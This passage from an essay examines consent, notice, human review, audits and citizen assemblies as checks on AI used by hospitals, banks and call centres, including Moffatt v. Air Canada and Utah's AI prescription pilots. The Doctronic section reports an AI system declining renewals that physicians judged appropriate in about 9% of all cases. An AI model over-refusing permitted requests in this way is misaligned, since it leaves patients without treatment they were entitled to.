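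In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone and cable companies, proposed rules that would let customers who reach a foreign call centre ask for a transfer to a representative in the United States. According to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026), companies could not make these callers wait longer than people whose calls went directly to a domestic centre. This safeguard is useful because long waits can discourage customers from asking for a transfer. But the right applies to calls that a foreign call centre is handling, so it may not help someone stuck with a chatbot.

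These rights cost money, because having enough agents to answer within three minutes means paying some of them to wait. Customers may cover that cost through higher prices, so people who are happy with the bot would subsidise those who aren't. The cost seems easier to justify for electricity and banking, where a mistake can leave someone without heating or money, than for a shop selling phone cases.

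### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers can also benefit when a company has to pay for its bot's mistakes. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied within the deadline. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

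Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy because the chatbot's reply linked to a page containing it. The airline also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission" in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

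The decision left open whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, its standard contract with passengers, but did not provide them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Moffatt also had to show that relying on the bot was reasonable, which a prominent warning beside the answer might have made harder. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

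Still, under Rivers's reasoning, a vague warning to check important information probably wouldn't protect a company, because it asks customers to do the double-checking he thought unnecessary. Utah addresses part of this problem by statute. A company accused of breaking the consumer protection laws enforced by the state's consumer agency can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement.

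A disclaimer would have left Moffatt with the loss and given the airline little reason to correct the bot. Liability moves the loss to the party that can fix the error, but the incentive is weak when few people claim. If a bot misled 500 customers at a cost of $650 each, they would lose $325,000. If only one in a hundred pursued a claim, the airline would pay $3,250 in damages, probably less than the cost of testing the bot properly.

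Moffatt's complaint may have helped other passengers more than the award did. Moffatt had sent Air Canada a screenshot, which made the chatbot's error easy to identify and hard to deny. In February 2023, a year before the decision, a representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

### The five conditions for customers

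| Condition | AI label | Recording notice | Disclaimer | Right to a person, as in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is told | Yes, if the label is clear and early | Yes about recording, seldom about AI analysis | Only that errors are possible | Not necessarily about AI |
| The person understands | Partly | Seldom how a vendor uses the call | Not which answers are wrong | Yes, since asking for a person needs no technical knowledge |
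| The person can refuse at tolerable cost | Only if a human agent is available | Only by using another channel | Only by ignoring the bot's advice | Yes, if the wait is short |
| The organisation treats the person differently | Not required | It may not record, but can end the call | No | Yes, a person takes over |
| Many refusals or complaints alter the system | No mechanism | Lawsuits can change the notice or the vendor's access | No, and it may discourage complaints | Only if the company studies the requests |

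A right to reach a person does well on this test partly because customers can use it after the bot has failed. Their requests are therefore evidence of how well the bot works, unlike a patient's refusal of a scribe before the visit. If requests for a human agent double the day after a software update, the company has a good reason to examine the update. It also has a financial reason, because each transfer takes up an agent's time.

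Staff may be the first to notice problems with a customer service bot. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and reversed the cuts. The error came to light because customers kept calling and the staff who answered had a union to speak for them, so customers did not need to refuse the bot formally.

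## What can do the work that blanket consent does not

Organisations can act before their staff have to expose a failing system, as staff at the Commonwealth Bank did. They can ask for consent more carefully, publish what they use, have people review decisions, test the software on a schedule, or give patients and workers a say in which systems to use. Each arrangement addresses different conditions of the test, so a hospital or bank will usually need more than one.

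### Separate questions near the time of use

A hospital could replace its blanket consent clause with three questions. May an AI scribe record this visit? May the company that makes the scribe use the recording to improve its product? May software suggest a diagnosis or treatment?

Some patients in the NYU Langone survey by Lawrence and colleagues were comfortable with a scribe but did not want its vendor to have their data, and they can't express both views with a single signature. The second question would help patients who object to reuse, but those who don't want the vendor to receive the audio at all would still have to refuse the scribe. In the same survey, 80 of the 103 patients wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. They could get an answer from a well-briefed nurse just before the recording starts, but not from a form signed at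 admission.

A hospital should ask patients to consent to diagnostic software only if the doctor can work without it. Otherwise it should tell patients about the software and leave out the tick box, since a refusal would have no effect.

Separate questions help patients understand what they are agreeing to and let the hospital treat those who refuse differently. The main difficulty is that the vendor's contract and software must let the hospital exclude one patient's recording from reuse. If the contract gives the vendor rights over all the audio, the vendor will get the recording even if the hospital has the patient's refusal on file.

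Timing matters because, as Solove points out, organisations tend to ask for consent when people are eager to get on with something else. He also describes a change to the Video Privacy Protection Act, which had required American companies to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed what the customer had watched. Netflix lobbied to make sharing on social media easier, and Congress amended the act so that one consent could cover two years of viewing. The law professor William McGeveran argued that people would think about each video if asked about it separately, but if asked only once might forget that they would rather keep some private. Similarly, a patient who accepts all recordings in January may not be thinking of the appointment about depression that she will book in June.

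A patient should be able to stop a recording by saying so, and to withdraw her consent later through the same phone number or website she uses for appointments. Solove values withdrawal because it gives people a way out even if their original consent was dubious. Staff should also explain the limits of withdrawal. The hospital can delete the audio, but the note will stay in her medical record, and a vendor can't easily remove the recording's influence from a model it has already trained.

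More questions bring more fatigue, as defenders of blanket consent will object, and a form with forty questions would be worse than one with a single clause. Solove proposes matching the request to the risk. A notice may be enough for a low-risk use, a riskier one needs active agreement, and a high-risk one needs something that slows people down, such as a warning. A hospital with forty systems might then ask patients about only two or three of them.

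It could also store a patient's standing answer, such as "never record me". People seem to like this approach, since 62% in the cookie experiment preferred to set their choice once. But the hospital has to enforce the stored answer. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of Do Not Track, a setting that let browsers ask websites not to track their users, partly to the lack of any way to enforce it. A stored refusal should therefore disable the record button, so that the patient isn't recorded even if a busy doctor overlooks the refusal.

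### An alternative of equal quality

A right to refuse is worth little if the alternative is slow or careless, so someone has to budget for a good alternative. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, and writing notes by hand takes five minutes longer per patient than checking the scribe's draft. If nine patients refuse the scribe, the notes take an extra 45 minutes, and the doctor has to see fewer patients or go home late.

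Refusing AI assistance is tolerable for patients if the clinic offers an equally good alternative. Providing one costs little while refusals are rare, and if many patients refuse, the expense gives the clinic's manager a reason to find out why.

The clinic can check whether the alternative is equal by comparing visit lengths, waiting times and complaints between patients who refused and those who accepted. A bank could compare how long each group waits for a decision. Without this comparison, the alternative is likely to get worse, because a manager who needs to cut costs will see that its staff are underused.

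Sometimes an institution cannot offer equal quality to people who refuse AI. If a program finds tumours that radiologists miss, a patient who refuses it will get a worse reading of her scan. The hospital should tell her so plainly and let her decide whether to have the scan read without the program.

### Notices that don't ask for agreement

Susser argues that the familiar criticisms of notice and consent undermine consent but not notice. People can't study every document closely enough to give informed consent, but they can still use some of what they learn. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life. On that view, even incomplete information can support someone's choices.

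Someone who learns from a notice that a website passes data to other companies might withhold certain details, and someone who learns that software decides on welfare benefits might realise they have a right to challenge the result. Advocacy groups and regulators can do more with the same notice because they employ lawyers and technical experts. The notice can also be much shorter than a contract, since nobody has to base a legally binding choice on it.

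Writing the notice may also change the organisation. Susser cites Peter Swire's account of a 1999 American law that required financial companies to send customers annual privacy notices. The notices were dense, but to draft them, many companies had to trace how data moved between their departments, often for the first time. Many found practices they decided to change. This supports the earlier argument that consent requests discipline organisations, although these companies did the work without collecting signatures. Swire's account doesn't show how many practices changed or how much customers gained.

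For AI, the most useful notice would probably be a public register. Each entry would give the system's name, vendor and purpose, the people it affects, the date and result of its latest test, and the person responsible for the system. At four hours an entry, a hospital with forty systems would need 160 hours to set up its register. A regulator or trade body should keep the registers in one place, because job applicants in New York had to search each employer's website separately. A researcher could then find every hospital that uses a program with a newly discovered fault.

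People can use a register to learn about the systems, and outsiders can use it to press for changes, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to refuse. It could also reassure people too much. Susser concedes that some users think a company protects their privacy simply because it has a privacy policy. His argument depends on the law already banning the worst practices, and publishing a list of badly tested systems would be a poor substitute for those bans.

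### Consent as weak permission

Solove would be wary of relying on better questions, because he thinks clear, documented consent can embolden a company to do more with people's data. His "murky consent" therefore gives a company only a limited licence, with duties attached. The company would have to act loyally, respect reasonable expectations, avoid unreasonable risk, and ask for consent without trickery and in a way that suits the risk.

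If a patient agrees to an AI scribe, she can reasonably expect the hospital to turn the recording into a note. She probably doesn't expect the vendor to use it to develop a new product, so her signature would not permit that, even if the form mentioned it. The duty of loyalty would also rule out most terms that make people give up their right to sue. Solove explains unreasonable risk by comparing it to food safety. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food, but the law does not let them consent to tainted food.

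These duties reduce the harm when people neither understand a clause nor refuse it, which is a realistic aim given how few read the terms. They don't help people do either. They also make companies less certain of their legal position, as Solove intends. He wants using data on the strength of murky consent to feel like "walking a minefield". Large companies with many lawyers may handle that uncertainty more easily than a small clinic. The proposal also depends on regulators who enforce it rigorously, as Solove acknowledges.

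A duty of loyalty suits doctors better than lenders, because a bank that put every applicant first could hardly charge interest. Solove wrote about personal data, not credit decisions, so a lender could apply the duty to how it uses an applicant's records and still reject applicants who are too risky.

Organisations can adopt much of this without new legislation. For example, a hospital's contract can limit the vendor's use of recordings to the purpose named to the patient, even if the patient signed a broader consent form.

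### How well human review works

Several laws give people a right to have a human review an automated decision. The review comes after the harm, but it can change how the organisation treats someone who never had a chance to refuse the software.

Few people use such rights, even when their chances are good. The best figures come from American health insurance, where insurers make many decisions without AI. According to the research organisation KFF, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 81.7% of those, at least in part. Of every 1,000 refusals, that is:

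117 appealed, about 96 overturned, 883 never re-examined

People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the 883 should be lower. Even if only a quarter of them were wrong, about 220 mistakes would go uncorrected, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. KFF found that people with plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in the same year.

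An organisation can find some of the other mistakes by having staff review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. This costs more than waiting for complaints, but the sample includes people who were too ill, busy or discouraged to complain.

The reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the software. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to below 50%. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, clerks overrode it in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

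Time pressure makes this worse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor who signs off that quickly can't be reading the files.

People don't always defer, however. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice the errors.

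A good procedure would therefore have reviewers read the file and write down their own view before they see the score. It would also give them enough time and let the affected person add evidence that the software never had.

The share of decisions that reviewers overturn doesn't show whether human review is working, because a rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers accept its decisions without much checking. To find out, a lender could mix 20 refusals that it knows to be wrong into a month's files. If the reviewers catch 18, the low rate is reassuring, but if they catch only six, the review is mostly a formality. Reviewing the 20 added files would take five hours at 15 minutes each.

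### Audits, incident reports and inspections

Audits can find faults before anyone complains, but they need a pass mark and a consequence for failing, and New York's Local Law 144 has neither. A hospital could set a standard such as "If the AI scribe invents or omits a medicine in more than one note in 200 in any language, we will stop using it for that language."

Verifying that standard takes a lot of clinician time. If the true error rate were exactly one in 200, the chance of finding no errors in 600 notes would be about 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰). The hospital would therefore need around 600 clean notes in each language to be reasonably confident that it had met the standard. At ten minutes a note, that is 100 hours of a clinician's time per language. Small clinics can't do this on their own and would have to share the work or rely on a regulator's tests.

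Staff can report faults that an audit misses, if they feel safe doing so. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others for the US aviation regulator, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. A bank could offer similar protection to a call centre worker who reports that the bot gives wrong advice, even if the worker had repeated that advice.

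Inspectors can demand records that neither staff nor customers would see, but they have limited time and can only inspect systems they know about, which is another reason to keep a register. Professional bodies add expertise, and a doctor who signs careless notes can lose their licence. But these bodies have to hear about a system early enough to influence it.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

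A pilot in Utah combines most of these checks. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. Utah's AI office can temporarily relax the state's licensing rules for a company that accepts conditions on what it does.

Patients give informed consent in the app, answer questions and scan their faces. The company's plan then has three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

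1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

Becker's Hospital Review describes the final check as a weekly sample. Before moving to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Patients can message a physician at any time without paying extra.

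The state's contract also limits what patients can sign away, whether or not they read the terms before tapping "agree". Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and the state must see the terms before the pilot begins. Nolla may not sell patients' data. It may give data to outside auditors vetted by the state, but must first remove identifying details from individual records.

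The state relies partly on results the company reports itself. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla sends the state monthly figures on patients served and outcomes. The outside auditors are important because the company has an interest in reaching the next stage.

### What Utah's earlier pilot found

Results from an earlier Utah pilot show how much depends on the definition of agreement. Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. Physicians were to check 250 cases before the AI acted without direct human oversight, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

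Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. When the AI recommended a renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. A second physician looked at the cases where the first had asked for more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would have failed the 95% standard that Nolla has to meet if judged by the first figure, but passed if judged by the second.

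The higher figure is generous, because the second opinion could only raise the score. Nobody seems to have asked a second physician to check the 91% that the first had approved. Doctors often disagree with one another, though, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It would be fairest to have two physicians judge every sampled case without seeing the AI's answer or each other's.

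The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those, or about 9% of all cases. Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more. Reviewers' judgments can thus change how the AI treats everyone. But a company will probably be quicker to fix excessive caution than excessive approval, since its customers want approvals.

The licensing board heard about the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, and they promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The state later removed one drug from the list, clarified liability in the terms and began an independent evaluation. Board members helped develop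 the acne pilot.

### How much a 10% sample can detect

In the final stage of the acne pilot, each wrong prescription has a one in ten chance of being in the physician's sample. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each error. With *k* errors, the chance of including at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.9ᵏ

The table applies this to some invented monthly volumes and error rates.

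| Prescriptions a month | Number sampled | Error rate | Wrong prescriptions | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 1% | 5 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1% | 20 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 2 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 65% |

The chance of sampling at least one wrong prescription would reach 95% only after the company had issued 29 of them. That may be acceptable for a mild cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner, and physicians should keep approving every prescription for that drug.

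These figures also depend on the physician recognising every error. If the physician recognises seven in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 20 errors falls from 88% to 77%.

Noticing that a system has got worse is harder. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. A monthly sample of 200 cases would then contain four errors on average instead of two. But even if nothing had changed, about one sample in seven would contain four or more errors, so the physician couldn't be sure without checking more cases. A sensible rule would require a larger sample after every update.

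Random samples can also miss faults that affect a small group. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have very dark skin, and the software misjudges ten of those 100. A 10% sample would include about ten of these patients and about one of the errors, which would look like an isolated mistake. If physicians reviewed 50 of the 100, they would find about five errors and would probably see the pattern.

Requiring no serious adverse events also gives limited reassurance. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients.

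Companies want to move to sampling because it costs less. At five minutes a case, reviewing 200 prescriptions takes about 17 hours, and reviewing all 2,000 takes 167. If a physician costs $150 an hour, the sample costs about $2,500 a month and the full review about $25,000. Two thousand patients paying the introductory price of $4.99 would bring in about $10,000, which would cover the sample but not the full review. Patients who can't get a dermatologist's appointment may gain more from the cheap service than they lose from having fewer prescriptions reviewed.

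### Patients, workers and consent assemblies

Experts can find errors, but they can't decide for patients whether a vendor should have their recordings. Affected people can make that choice together. Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, in which a group randomly selected to resemble the wider population decides for everyone whether to accept a use of data. Its members would hear from different sides, discuss the proposed use and set conditions.

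They give three reasons for this. Organisations can't always reach everyone whose data they use, one person's data often reveals something about others, and individuals can't realistically inform themselves about every request. An assembly's refusal, unlike one patient's, would also affect the whole system.

A hospital with 200,000 patients could pay 30 of them $200 a day to serve on a four-day panel about its use of AI. This would cost $24,000, or 12 cents per patient, and the members would spend about 960 hours on the question. If every patient spent ten minutes on a form instead, they would spend more than 33,000 hours in total and understand less than the panel members.

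Nobody has yet shown that citizens' assemblies work for AI. Kyi and colleagues describe how they might operate in two imagined scenarios and leave trials to later research. They point to Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, which show that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate about difficult subjects. They also cite an experiment in which participants negotiating over privacy reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes, though judging a hospital's software would take longer than that.

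A small assembly can also miss minorities. If 5% of patients speak little English, a purely random group of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them, so the organisers should reserve places. The hospital could influence the result by choosing the speakers.

The hardest objection is that one person can't ordinarily consent for another. Under California law, an assembly of patients could not waive a woman's right to refuse a recording. It would be better to let the assembly reject a system or set conditions for everyone, while individuals could still refuse what it accepts.

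German works councils, which employees elect, already have binding powers of this kind. An employer needs the council's agreement, or a conciliation board's ruling, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council must also approve guidelines for selecting new staff, including any the employer uses AI to draw up. This gives job applicants some protection, because the council has the knowledge and power to object, but it represents current employees, whose interests may differ from applicants'.

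### A better clause and what must stand behind it

The hospital's original clause was "We may use AI tools to assist in providing services." For an AI scribe, it could be replaced with this:

"With your permission, an AI program will record this visit and draft your doctor's notes, which your doctor will check. You can say no or stop the recording at any time. If you do, your doctor will take notes by hand, and your visit will be no shorter. The company that makes the program may not use your recording for anything else unless you agree separately. Our website and front desk have a list of the other AI systems we use and their latest test results. You can report a mistake by calling this number."

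The hospital can keep those promises only if it has procedures behind them:

1. The doctor records the patient's answer before the scribe can start, and no template fills it in automatically.
2. The vendor's contract bans other uses without separate consent, and the vendor confirms each deletion.
3. The schedule leaves time for handwritten notes, and a manager compares the visits of patients who refuse with everyone else's.
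4. A named person keeps the register, approves each new system and orders a new test after a major update. Staff ask patients again if the purpose changes.
5. Clinicians compare a random sample of notes with the audio before the hospital deletes it, and check extra notes for groups that the scribe may serve badly.
6. One office receives refusals, complaints and staff reports, and has the power to suspend the scribe. It decides in advance how many serious errors will trigger a suspension.
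7. A patient panel and an outside auditor see the results, and nothing in the hospital's terms limits its liability for the scribe's mistakes.

A lender would need different promises, since it can rarely let borrowers avoid a credit check. It could offer specific reasons, a way to correct the data, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the score. An employer could promise that a person will read every application, if it has enough recruiters. An organisation should leave out any promise it can't yet keep.
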